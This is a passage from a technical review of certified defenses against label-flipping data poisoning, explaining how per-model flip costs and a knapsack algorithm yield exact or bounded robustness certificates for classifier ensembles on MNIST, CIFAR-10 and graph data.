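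The drawback is that the defender must compute the kernel between all pairs of training examples and solve a system of equations with it. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion pairs. Splitting the data into ten subsets reduces the total to 250 million. For an SVM with a small C, the defender needs only the similarities between the test input and the training examples. The defender doesn't have to calculate the threshold for C, because every C below it gives the same predictions.

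### Flip costs for ordinary networks

A defender whose base models are finite networks can bound the effect of flips on training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this for gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in which each step adjusts every parameter by a small multiple of the average gradient over a batch of examples. The method keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted attack.

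Suppose a parameter starts at 1, the batch has four examples whose gradients add up to 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. If one flip can raise that sum by at most 4 or lower it by at most 2, the average gradient lies between 0 and 1.5. After the step, the parameter lies between 0.85 and 1. The next step has to bound the gradients over every parameter value in the current intervals and over new flips in the next batch. After training, if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the allowed flips cannot change the prediction.

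The bounds are valid but can be very loose. The method assumes the worst flips for each parameter separately, although there may be no single set of flips that is worst for all of them. The looseness also accumulates during training, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless within a few steps, especially with many classes.

They nevertheless used the method to compute flip costs for an ensemble of finite linear models, by increasing the permitted number of flips until the certificate first failed. That number is a lower bound on the flips needed to change the vote to any class, so they used it as the flip cost for every class. This is valid, but it assigns the same cost to classes that take few flips to reach and classes that take many. Rerunning the certificate for each number of flips is also slow, which limited their test to CIFAR-10 with few subsets.

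Exact answers for finite models are possible, but so far only for very small ones. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write every step of gradient training, the attacker's choices and the final predictions into one optimisation problem. In their test on linear models, the attacker chose which labels to flip to cause as many errors as possible on 40 test points. With 100 training examples and a one-hour limit, the solver found provably optimal label flips only for attacks of up to five flips. For larger attacks, it ran out of time but still returned valid bounds. The result holds only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data.

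Smoothed linear models also allow a bound on the number of flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider how a linear classifier would behave if each training label had been randomly changed with a fixed probability, and bound the chance that its prediction switches from one class to another. Their certificate uses only the strongest rival class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues apply the bound to each rival separately, which gives a lower bound on the number of flips needed to reach each one. Unlike the gradient method, this can show that one class takes more flips to reach than another.

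### Infinite width and small C

ScaLabelCert's results for neural networks are exact only at infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has m units, the difference between its output and that of the SVM is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln m}{\sqrt m}$$

with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as m grows. This expression falls from about 0.22 at m = 1,000 to 0.014 at m = 1,000,000. It leaves out a constant factor, so these figures show only how slowly the difference shrinks. If the SVM's score after the worst r flips is closer to zero than this difference, a real network may already have changed its prediction. The true flip cost of a finite network can therefore be higher or lower than the computed one.

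The certified networks are also simple. For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used one infinitely wide hidden layer without a non-linear activation, on top of SimCLR features. Most of the image recognition happens in the SimCLR feature extractor, an ordinary finite network that label flips cannot affect.

An SVM normally gives most weight to examples near the boundary and can ignore the rest, but with a small C every example gets full weight. This makes the model harder to manipulate but prevents training from correcting the model's mistakes. If most weights are positive, a class with many more examples than the others will also tend to win simply because it has more labels to add up.

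The condition becomes stricter as the training set grows, because each row sum has one term per example. If all kernel values were 1, a model trained on 50,000 examples would need C to be at most 0.00002, while one trained on a subset of 50 could use any value up to 0.02. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured the accuracy of single models and ensembles over a range of C values and judged it still competitive when C was small. With their MNIST features and kernel, the threshold for C was in the hundreds, so they saw no need to repeat the test.

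## Separate training subsets with different costs per vote

Once the defender knows how many label flips it takes to move each base model to each class, they must find the combination of vote changes that alters the ensemble's prediction with the fewest total flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, EnsembleCert, does this for ensembles like SS-DPA, in which every label belongs to exactly one subset.

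Flipping labels in one subset doesn't affect the models trained on the others, so the fewest flips needed to produce a given combination of votes is the sum of the fewest needed in each subset. The minimal attack size is the smallest such sum among the combinations that change the prediction.

### Two classes

With two classes, every changed vote narrows the gap between them by two, so the attacker has to change a fixed number of votes. The attacker picks the ones that take the fewest label flips. In the email example, one of the two spam votes has to change, and the easier one takes three flips.

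Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, solved this case for ensembles that predict a number. Their ensemble returns the median of its base models' predictions, and the defender wants a guarantee that the median stays at or below some threshold. Each prediction is therefore either low (at or below the threshold) or high (above it). If the number of models N is odd and m of them are low, the attacker has to push m − (N − 1)/2 of the low ones above the threshold. The certified radius is one less than the sum of that many of the smallest costs.

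In Hammoudeh and Lowd's example, five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the threshold is 5.4, and pushing the models above it takes 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 changes respectively. Four models are below the threshold, so the attacker has to push two of them above it. The two easiest take 3 + 4 = 7 changes, so the ensemble withstands six. If the defender assumed that any model could cross the threshold after one change, they could guarantee that the ensemble withstands only one. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption. Their changes are insertions or deletions of examples, but the calculation is the same for label flips. Finding the smallest numbers of changes takes time linear in N, because it doesn't require sorting the whole list.

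### Why a third class complicates the choice

With three or more classes, a vote taken from the winner can go to different classes, at different costs and with different effects. Suppose five base models vote on classes A, B and C, and ties go to the earlier letter:

| Base model | Present vote | Flips for a vote "A" | Flips for a vote "B" | Flips for a vote "C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
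| 2 | A | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | C | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A wins with three votes, while B and C get one each. A leads by two votes, and half of that is one, so the black-box formula certifies one flip.

In this example, five flips are enough to change the prediction from A to B. Two flips move model 1's vote to C and three move model 2's to B, which leaves A with one vote and B and C with two each, and B wins the tie. The two-class method misses this because it considers only moving two votes from A to B, which takes at least 3 + 6 = 9 flips, or two from A to C, which takes at least 2 + 7 = 9. It therefore wrongly certifies the prediction against eight flips.

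Moving a vote from A to C doesn't add to B's total, but it takes a vote away from A with two flips instead of six. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that the defender therefore needs to know the number of flips required for every model and class, even though the black-box argument involves only the winner's models and its strongest rivals.

No attack with four flips exists. If only one model changes its vote, A still has at least two votes and no rival has more than two, so A wins. Changing two votes takes at least 2 + 3 = 5 flips, because the two models that need the fewest flips need 2 and 3. The minimal attack size is therefore 5 and the certified radius is 4.

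The radius is also larger than two flips, the most that the black-box formula can certify with five models, even when the vote is unanimous. The white-box certificate does not have this limit, because the minimal attack size can exceed the number of models.

### The integer program

For larger ensembles, the defender needs a general method. Let a be the class that wins before the attack, and let v_ik be 1 if base model i votes for class k after the attack and 0 otherwise. The cheapest way to make a rival c win is the solution to this integer program:

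$$P_1(c)=\min_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho(i,k)\,v_{ik}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k}v_{ik}=1\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i}(v_{ic}-v_{ik})\ \ge\ s_{kc}\ \text{ for every } k\neq c,\qquad v_{ik}\in\{0,1\}$$

The equation gives each model one vote. The number s_kc is 1 if class k has a lower index than c, and 0 otherwise. Class c must therefore get more votes than every class that would beat it in a tie, but needs only as many votes as each of the others. The minimal attack size is the smallest P₁(c) over the K − 1 rival classes.

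The difficulty is that c has to stay ahead of K − 1 classes at once, and each vote that the attacker moves can affect two of those comparisons. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore drop all of them except the comparison with the original winner:

$$P_2(c)=\min_{v}\ \sum_{i,k}\rho(i,k)\,v_{ik}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k}v_{ik}=1\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i}(v_{ic}-v_{ia})\ \ge\ s_{ac},\qquad v_{ik}\in\{0,1\}$$

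Here c only has to beat a, even if some third class ends up ahead of both.

### Beating the old winner is enough

Dropping conditions usually gives only a lower bound, but here the smallest value stays the same:

$$\min_{c\neq a}P_1(c)=\min_{c\neq a}P_2(c)$$

For one direction, if c wins, it also beats a, so every solution of the original program also satisfies the relaxed one. Therefore P₂(c) is at most P₁(c) for every rival c, and the smallest P₂ is at most the smallest P₁.

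For the other direction, let c be the rival with the smallest P₂, and take the lowest-cost votes that put c ahead of a. With these votes a rival of a wins, either c or another class, so the smallest P₁ is at most their cost, which is the smallest P₂. The two minima are therefore equal.

As with a single base model, an untargeted attack succeeds even if a third class ends up ahead.

For one particular class, the two programs can differ. In the example, they give these results:

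| Rival | Flips to beat A (P₂) | Flips to win (P₁) |
|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

As before, C beats A with the fewest flips when the attacker moves model 1 to C and model 2 to B. C then has two votes and A has one, but B also has two and wins the tie. To make C win, the attacker can move models 1 and 4 to C with 2 + 5 = 7 flips, which gives C three votes, A two and B none. Six or fewer flips are not enough, because they can add at most one vote for C. C would then have at most two of the five votes, so A or B would have at least two and beat C, which loses ties to both.

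The relaxed value P₂ is correct for the class that needs the fewest label changes to win. If c has the smallest P₁, then P₂(c) is at least the smallest P₂, which equals P₁(c), and at most P₁(c), so the two are equal. For any other class, P₂ is only a lower bound on the number of label changes a targeted attack needs. P₁ for a chosen class can also be computed in polynomial time, but with a different algorithm.

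### Closing the gap by 0, 1 or 2

The relaxed program depends only on the gap between a and c. If n_a and n_c are their present vote counts, the attacker has to close the gap by

$$D=n_a-n_c+s_{ac}$$

votes. In the example, both B and C trail A by two and would lose a tie with it, so D is 3 for each.

Each base model has at most three options worth considering:

| Present vote | Vote after the attack | Gap closes by |
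|---|---|---|
| any | unchanged | 0 |
| a | the cheapest class other than a | 1, or 2 if that class is c |
| a | c | 2 |
| another class | c | 1 |

No other move helps the attacker. Moving a vote away from c or towards a widens the gap, and moving a vote from one third class to another doesn't change it. If a model's vote moves from a to a third class, the choice of third class doesn't affect the gap, so the attacker picks the one that requires the fewest label changes.

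This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which items come in groups and the solver must pick exactly one from each. Here each base model is a group and its options are the items. The solver must reduce the gap by at least D with the fewest label changes in total.

The textbook version of the problem maximises value within a weight limit. Mohgaonkar and colleagues convert to this form by turning each option with flip cost ρ and gap reduction r into an item with value ρ_max − ρ and weight 2 − r, where ρ_max is the largest flip cost. The weight limit is 2N − D. For rival B in the example, ρ_max is 8 and the limit is 10 − 3 = 7. The best value is 35, which corresponds to 5 × 8 − 35 = 5 flips.

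### Filling in the table

Dynamic programming solves the problem by adding one base model at a time. Let F_i(g) be the lowest cost of closing the gap by at least g votes with the first i models. With no models, closing it by 0 costs nothing and closing it by more is impossible, so F₀(0) = 0 and F₀(g) = ∞ for g > 0. After that,

$$F_i(g)=\min_{(r,\rho)}\big[\rho+F_{i-1}(\max(g-r,\,0))\big]$$

where the minimum runs over the options of model i, each with reduction r and cost ρ. The last entry, F_N(D), is P₂(c).

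For rival B, the models have these options besides keeping their vote:

| Base model | Close the gap by 1 | Close the gap by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 flips (to C) | 6 flips (to B) |
| 2 | none worth using | 3 flips (to B) |
| 3 | none worth using | 8 flips (to B) |
| 4 | none | none |
| 5 | 4 flips (to B) | none |

Model 2 could also close the gap by one for seven flips by voting for C, but voting for B does more for three. Model 4 already votes for B. The table of lowest costs is then:

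| Models considered | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | impossible |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The first 5 in the last column is the sum of three flips that move model 2 to B, closing the gap by two, and two more flips, the fewest that can close it by one with model 1. Closing the gap by three would take at least 8 + 2 = 10 flips using model 3 and at least 4 + 3 = 7 using model 5, so neither improves on 5.

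For rival C, model 1 can narrow the gap by two with two flips. Model 2 can narrow it by one with three flips, by voting for B, or by two with seven. Model 3 can narrow it by two with eight flips, and model 4 by one with five. The fewest flips that close the gap of three are 2 + 3 = 5, using models 1 and 2. The minimum is five for both rivals, so the certificate is four flips.

If the algorithm also records which option produced each entry, the defender can trace the final entry back to the votes that the attack changes. Counting those votes shows which class wins. For rival C, the winner is B.

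### Why the running time is polynomial

Each table entry takes at most three comparisons. The table has N rows, not counting the starting row, and D is at most N + 1, so filling it takes time proportional to N² for each rival. Repeating this for all K − 1 rivals takes time proportional to K × N². For 1,000 models and ten classes, that is roughly 27 million comparisons.

The multiple-choice knapsack problem is NP-hard in general. The standard table method is only pseudo-polynomial, because the table has a column for every whole number up to the weight limit. Here the limit is a number of votes, at most 2N, and the input already contains N × K flip costs, K for each of the N models. The table therefore cannot be exponentially larger than the input.

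The number of flips needed to change each vote doesn't affect the size of the table. The algorithm only adds and compares these numbers, so it takes the same number of steps whether a vote needs three flips or three thousand. A table with a column for every possible number of flips would also work, but it would grow with the number of training labels.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues compare their method with a worst case of 2^(N×K) steps for the original program, multiplied by K to cover all classes. The 2^(N×K) term counts every way to set N × K yes-or-no variables, including settings in which a model votes for several classes or for none. Only K^N settings give each model exactly one vote. In the five-model example, only 3^5 = 243 of the 2^15 = 32,768 settings are valid vote patterns. A direct search can check each valid pattern for any change of winner, so it needs to list the patterns only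 once.

Enumeration is still impractical with the corrected count. For 50 models and ten classes, the correction reduces the number of combinations from about 3 × 10^150 to 10^50, while the knapsack method needs about 70,000 comparisons.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), a poster for an ICLR 2026 workshop, lists relaxing exactness for faster certification as future work. A faster method can still be exact at the level of votes, because no model closes the gap by more than two. Let p be the fewest label changes that make a model close the gap by at least one, and q the fewest that make it close the gap by two.

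- If q is at least 2p, or the model cannot close the gap by two, the defender can treat its options as separate steps that each close the gap by one. The first costs p and the second, if there is one, costs q − p. The second step is never cheaper than the first, so picking the cheapest steps overall never takes them in the wrong order.
- If q is less than 2p, it never pays to have two such models close the gap by one each. Having only the one with the smaller q close it by two costs less. At most one model of this kind therefore closes the gap by one, and the rest of the reduction comes from the smallest values of q.

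The defender can sort both groups, use running totals to find the lowest cost of each possible reduction within each group, and then try every way of dividing D between the groups. This takes time proportional to N log N per rival. In the example with rival B, the separate steps cost 2, 4 and 4, and the moves that close the gap by two cost 3 and 8. Taking the lowest-cost option from each group again gives 2 + 3 = 5.

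### When the flip costs are only bounds

For more than two classes, ScaLabelCert gives lower and upper bounds on the flip costs instead of exact values. The defender can run the knapsack algorithm once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds.

The flip costs don't affect which patterns of votes change the prediction. Replacing the costs with lower bounds therefore cannot increase the total cost of any such pattern. If the algorithm then returns L, the minimal attack size is at least L, and the prediction is certified against L − 1 label flips. Replacing the costs with upper bounds cannot decrease any total, so the result U is at least the minimal attack size.

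If each upper bound comes with a list of label flips that moves the model to the class in question, U also comes with a working attack. Each list changes labels in a different subset, so the defender can combine the lists for the chosen votes and retrain the models to check the attack.

Suppose the defender in the five-model example knows that moving model 1 to C takes one to three flips and moving model 2 to B takes three or four, and knows all other costs exactly. The lower bounds give 1 + 3 = 4 and the upper bounds give 3 + 4 = 7, so the minimal attack size is between 4 and 7 and the defender can certify robustness to three flips. The true minimal attack size is 5, so a defender who knew every cost exactly could certify four.

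Uncertainty about one model's cost doesn't always matter. Take the cheapest attack under the lower bounds and price the same votes with the upper bounds. The result is at least U, so

$$U-L\ \le\ \sum_{i\ \text{changed}}\big(\text{upper bound}_i-\text{lower bound}_i\big)$$

where the sum covers only the votes that this attack changes. In the example, the two uncertain costs have ranges of 2 and 1, which add up to exactly the difference between 7 and 4. A wide range for model 3 would have had no effect as long as its lower bound stayed at 8. To narrow the final range, a defender should therefore start with the models in the cheapest attack.

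The black-box certificate is the special case in which the lower bound is 1 for every class a model doesn't already vote for. The smallest attack then moves votes directly from the winner to its strongest rival, which takes D/2 flips, rounded up. In the example, D is 3, so the attack needs two flips and the prediction is certified against one. Any valid lower bounds of at least 1 give a certificate at least as good.

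The gradient method of Sosnin, Müller and colleagues gives only one lower bound per model, which the defender has to use for every class. In the five-model example, the best such bounds would be 2, 3, 8, 4 and 4. The algorithm would assume that two flips can move model 1's vote to B, although this takes six. It would still return 5, because changing any two votes takes at least five flips. The certificate could be much too low in an ensemble where a few flips can move a vote to a class with no chance of winning, but moving it to the strongest rival takes many.

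An estimate that is neither a lower nor an upper bound can produce a false certificate. If the defender put the cost of moving model 1 to C at four flips instead of two, the algorithm would return 7 and certify the prediction against six flips, although five are enough to change it. The same risk arises if a defender computes flip costs for infinitely wide networks but deploys finite ones.

### Related methods and later work

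Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe EnsembleCert as the first white-box framework for ensembles with separate training subsets. Hammoudeh and Lowd had already given each base model its own cost, but only for two outcomes, where a changed vote can only move to the other outcome. EnsembleCert adds a separate cost for each class and an efficient way to combine these costs.

PECAN (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2023) also uses information about the individual networks in such an ensemble. It defends against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and plants a trigger in the test input. It trains networks on disjoint subsets of the data and uses existing methods to certify each one against changes to the test input. These certificates don't give the number of label flips that would change a network's vote.

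In the Imperial College London thesis *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, Ooi sets up a mixed-integer program for many predictions at once. The program can include the certified robustness of each base model, which Ooi computes with the gradient method. The knapsack algorithm cannot replace this program because it handles one prediction at a time, and an attacker's flips in one subset can change the votes of the model trained on that subset for several test inputs.

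Knowing the flip costs is especially useful when labels are too scarce to split into many subsets. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem on the Cora-ML citation network, where splitting the labels into 281 subsets leaves each model an average of four labels for seven classes. With 80 subsets, an ensemble of standard graph networks had a clean accuracy of about 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single network trained on all the labels.

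The solution keeps the large number of subsets but gives each model extra labels. It spreads the labels in a subset to neighbouring nodes in the graph, trains a network on them, and then adds the network's most confident predictions as labels. Each model's pseudo-labels come only from its own subset, so flipping a label still affects only one model. This raised clean accuracy to around 80%.

Gosch and colleagues certify these ensembles with the black-box formula. They object that Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method for large datasets lowers clean accuracy and is valid only for infinitely wide networks. (Lukas Gosch and Stephan Günnemann worked on both papers.) Both objections concern how ScaLabelCert finds flip costs, and neither affects the knapsack step, which works with valid lower bounds from any source. For models with pseudo-labels, however, those bounds would have to account for every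 pseudo-label that a flip might change. One flipped label could spread to many neighbouring nodes, so the real flip costs may be low.

The costs can also count changes other than label flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest using EnsembleCert against attackers who slightly alter the features of training examples but not the labels. Then ρ(i,c) would be the number of examples the attacker must alter to move model i to class c. They note that finding these costs efficiently remains an open problem. The defender would also need a different way to split the data, because SS-DPA sorts examples by their features. Altering one image could change its place in the order and push other images into different subsets, so a single alteration could affect several models.

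## What exact costs show on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mohgaonkar and colleagues computed flip costs for real ensembles and combined them with the knapsack method. On CIFAR-10, ensembles of ten models sometimes withstood more label flips than ensembles of a thousand, and a single model trained on all the labels did better than the ensembles they compared it with. They therefore doubt that strong guarantees require many small subsets, the approach Levine and Feizi used to obtain their large certificates.

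### The experiments

Mohgaonkar and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the two-class task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. They fed Levine and Feizi's pretrained RotNet and SimCLR features into infinitely wide networks, which they implemented as the equivalent kernel methods, either an SVM with a small C or kernel regression with various regularisation strengths λ. The MNIST network had one convolutional layer.

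They report certified accuracy and the median number of certified flips among correctly classified inputs. The median alone can mislead. A classifier that always predicted class 1 would withstand any number of flips, so its median would be as high as possible, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%.

### Ten subsets and a thousand

With strongly regularised kernel regression, the medians were higher for a few large subsets than for many small ones:

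| Dataset | λ | Subsets | Labels per subset | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 173 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 5,000 | 356 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1,200 | 50 | 82 |

With ten subsets, the black-box formula can certify at most five flips, so nearly all of the 219 comes from knowing the flip costs. Even an attack that changed all ten votes would need an average of 22 flips per vote. With 1,000 subsets, knowing the flip costs seems to add almost nothing. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the 219 as 26.5% higher than the black-box result with 100 times as many subsets, which implies the black-box median is also about 173.

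Ten subsets are still not the best choice on this evidence. Levine and Feizi reached a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 subsets and 645 on MNIST with 3,000, and they counted all test images, which is the stricter measure. With 1,200 subsets of MNIST, their median was 485, compared with 82 for kernel regression with the same kind of features and the same number of labels per model. Much of the drop from 356 to 82 may therefore come from using kernel regression with the same λ on only 50 labels, whereas a defender would choose λ separately for each number of subsets.

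### Why the total can stay the same

With the SVM, the medians for CIFAR-10 and the 1-versus-7 task hardly depended on the number of subsets until the white-box and black-box certificates met. On MNIST, the median fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The SVM's CIFAR-10 medians were also well below 219. The workshop poster by Mohgaonkar and colleagues plots them on a scale that ends near 125 flips.

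A simplified case suggests why the median can stay so flat. Suppose 10,000 training labels all have equal weight, with 6,000 for class 2 and 4,000 for class 1. Every subset has the same 60:40 split, and ties go to class 1. To change the prediction to class 1, the attacker needs this many flips:

| Subsets | Labels per subset | Flips per vote | Votes to change | Total flips | Total if one flip changed any vote |
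|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Going from 10 to 100 subsets means the attacker must change ten times as many votes, but each vote takes a tenth as many flips, so the total stays at 500. The last column shows the total that a defender who sees only the votes must assume. It reaches the true total at 1,000 subsets, where one flip is enough to change a vote. The two certificates converge as subsets get smaller because the number of flips needed to change a vote falls towards 1.

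Real subsets don't all have the same split. Small ones vary more by chance, so some already vote for the wrong class and others have a lead of only one or two labels. An attacker can pick those with the narrowest leads, which lowers the total number of labels that must change. This may partly explain the early drop on MNIST.

### Weak regularisation reverses the trend

For kernel regression, the effect of adding subsets depends on λ. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of subsets. The trend reversed between λ = 1 and λ = 5, and at λ = 100 the median fell as the number of subsets grew. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest that some λ between 1 and 5 might keep the median as flat across subset counts as it was for the SVM. MNIST showed the same reversal, but at much smaller values of λ.

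They attribute the reversal to the stability of the base models. With a small λ, a few flips can change a model's vote even if it was trained on thousands of labels. The ensemble then behaves much like those in the last column of the table, where all the robustness comes from having many votes.

The regression weights are w = (Q + λI)⁻¹q, so stability depends on λ. As an example, let two training inputs each have kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, and let their similarities to the test input be 0.9 and 0.7. With λ = 0.01, the weights are about 1.33 and −0.49. If both labels are +1, the score is 0.84, and flipping the first label lowers it by 2.66, more than three times the original score. With λ = 100, both weights are positive and nearly proportional to the similarities, and flipping the first label lowers the score by only 1.1 times its original value.

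With thousands of labels, large weights of opposite sign can mostly cancel, leaving a small score that a few flips can reverse. Strong regularisation spreads the influence over many labels, so the attacker must flip more of them.

### One model against many

In the simplified case, a single model withstands twice as many flips as an ensemble of 10, 100 or 1,000 models. The attacker must cancel class 2's whole lead of 2,000 labels to change the single model's prediction, but only the lead in half of the subsets to change the ensemble's. After 500 flips, 5,500 of the 10,000 labels still support class 2, but its remaining lead is all in the subsets the attacker didn't change.

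On CIFAR-10, a single SVM trained on all 50,000 labels had higher certified accuracy than ensembles of 10, 100 and 1,000 SVMs. For some images, no attack of up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, could change its correct prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues contrast this with Levine and Feizi, who certified no image beyond 500 flips. The difference is partly due to the certificate rather than the ensemble, because the black-box formula can certify at most 500 flips with 1,000 subsets.

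On the 1-versus-7 task, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy close to 80% at the attack size where the best ensemble, with ten subsets, dropped to zero. A single smoothed linear classifier also beat ensembles of such classifiers on CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues didn't test a single kernel regression model on the full MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set, because that would require the kernel values between all pairs of training images.

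More subsets don't always make an ensemble weaker than a single model. If the simplified case had 10,000 subsets with one label each, the models would vote 6,000 to 4,000 for class 2, and the attacker would again need 1,000 flips. With equal weights, an ensemble of one-label models is the same classifier as a single model that counts all the labels. Levine and Feizi's one-label ensemble for the digits 1 and 7, which withstood 5,952 flips, works this way.

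### The case for many subsets

The main theoretical argument for partitioning comes from *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose that the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can defeat any learner trained on n examples by inserting and removing, on average, a number of examples of the order of

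$$\frac{n}{m}$$

"Defeat" means that the learner predicts the right class with probability at most 1/K, no better than guessing among K classes. Intuitively, if one example in m is poisoned, a random sample of m examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs m examples won't reliably get a clean sample.

Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for three kinds of task. In the easiest, the examples already fall into K perfect clusters, and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. This takes on the order of K clean examples. Each cluster contains about 1/K of the data, so an attacker who corrupts about that share can hide the right label for one cluster. The second task is pure memorisation, in which knowing one input's label doesn't help predict any other's. In the third, each class forms a round Gaussian cloud around an unknown centre.

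The half-the-gap formula shows why partitioning comes within a constant factor of this limit. A defender can split n examples into n/m subsets of m examples each. If the right class leads its strongest rival by a share τ of the votes, the formula certifies about

$$\frac{\tau n}{2m}$$

changes. With 50,000 examples, subsets of 50 and a lead of 40% of the votes, that is 200 changes. The way to improve the defence is therefore to find a learner that needs fewer examples and use more subsets.

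Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this on DPA by training the base models on automatically altered copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, the models reached about the same accuracy with half as much data. With the training set split into correspondingly more subsets, the ensemble withstood roughly twice as many insertions and deletions at similar certified accuracy. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the ensemble withstood attacks more than three times as large.

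These results don't contradict those of Mohgaonkar and colleagues. A single model that withstands twice as many flips as an ensemble is still within a constant factor of the ensemble's robustness. The conjecture also concerns attackers who can insert and remove whole examples. An attacker who can only flip labels is weaker, so a defence against label flips might exceed the conjectured limit.

The conjecture compares partitioning with the best possible defence, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues compare an ensemble with a single model of the same type. Their single models did well because they were stable and the defender could calculate how stable. If a model is unstable, or nobody can calculate its flip costs, an ensemble trained on many subsets still provides a guarantee that a single model cannot.

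Mohgaonkar and colleagues also object that heavy partitioning requires training a prohibitively large number of networks. The number of networks is a poor guide to training time, because each one trains on only a fraction of the data and can be smaller. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi measured this on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They divided each layer's width by the square root of the number of models. Training 16 such networks took 2.9 hours in total on one graphics processor, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width network. Prediction was slower, taking 78 seconds instead of 14 for 50,000 pictures. They timed at most 16 models, so the result may not hold for a thousand.

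### Certification time

On CIFAR-10, certification took an average of about 5 seconds per image with 50 subsets and just under 2 minutes with 500. On MNIST, the average ranged from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran these calculations on CPUs and used GPUs only to compute the kernel. At these rates, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 14 hours with 50 subsets and about two weeks with 500.

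With few subsets, the program spends most of its time computing flip costs, especially their upper bounds. An upper bound takes up to m² steps for a subset of m labels, and the program computes upper bounds for one test image at a time, while it computes lower bounds in batches of 100 images. With many subsets, the knapsack step takes most of the time because its running time grows with the square of the number of models.

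They give no percentages, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate. Going from 50 to 500 subsets multiplies the knapsack work by 100, so if the knapsack took at most 2 minutes with 500 subsets, it took at most about 1.2 of the 5 seconds with 50. Computing the flip costs then took at least three quarters of those 5 seconds. Going from 50 to 500 subsets also cuts the worst-case work for the upper bounds to a tenth, because there are ten times as many subsets but each takes a hundredth of the steps.

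Better code could probably shorten the longer running times a lot. For 500 models and ten classes, the knapsack step needs roughly 7 million comparisons, which a compiled program can make in well under a second.

### Where the results are exact

"Exact" in the paper's title applies to single kernel models with any number of classes and to two-class ensembles. For ensembles with more than two classes, ScaLabelCert only bounds the flip costs, so the ensemble results for the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks are also bounds.

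The upper and lower bounds on the median largely coincide, but the two bounds can still differ for individual images even when their medians match. If the certified accuracy curves matched at every attack size, the bounds would agree for at least every correctly classified image, because an image's lower bound can never exceed its upper bound.

A defender can avoid the gap between infinitely wide and finite networks by deploying the kernel method itself. The CIFAR-10 network has no non-linear activation, so its kernel is the inner product of the SimCLR features, apart from scaling and possibly an added constant. Kernel regression with this kernel is ridge regression, so the CIFAR-10 regression results apply to a standard, finite linear model.

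The experiments provide less evidence about finite networks with non-linear layers. The white-box certificate gave much higher certified accuracy than the black-box formula in the ensemble test that used flip costs from the gradient method, but the base models in that test were linear.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared single models. ScaLabelCert certified more CIFAR-10 images for its infinitely wide network than the gradient method did for a linear layer trained for two epochs (passes through the data). The gradient bounds are loose, so the linear layer may be more robust than its certificate guarantees.

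None of these experiments measured the flip costs of the networks that Levine and Feizi trained, so the ensembles of those networks could withstand considerably more label flips than their black-box certificates guarantee.

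## Forcing a chosen class, and votes with unequal weights

The experiments above measured untargeted attacks, but some attackers need a particular class. Someone who wants a phishing email classified as an invoice gains nothing if the ensemble classifies it as advertising. For a chosen class, the knapsack method gives only a lower bound. In the five-model example, it returned five flips for class C, which actually requires seven. Mohgaonkar and colleagues present the exact targeted program as exponential and offer no faster exact method, but election researchers had already found a polynomial-time solution to the same problem.

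### Base models as voters with prices

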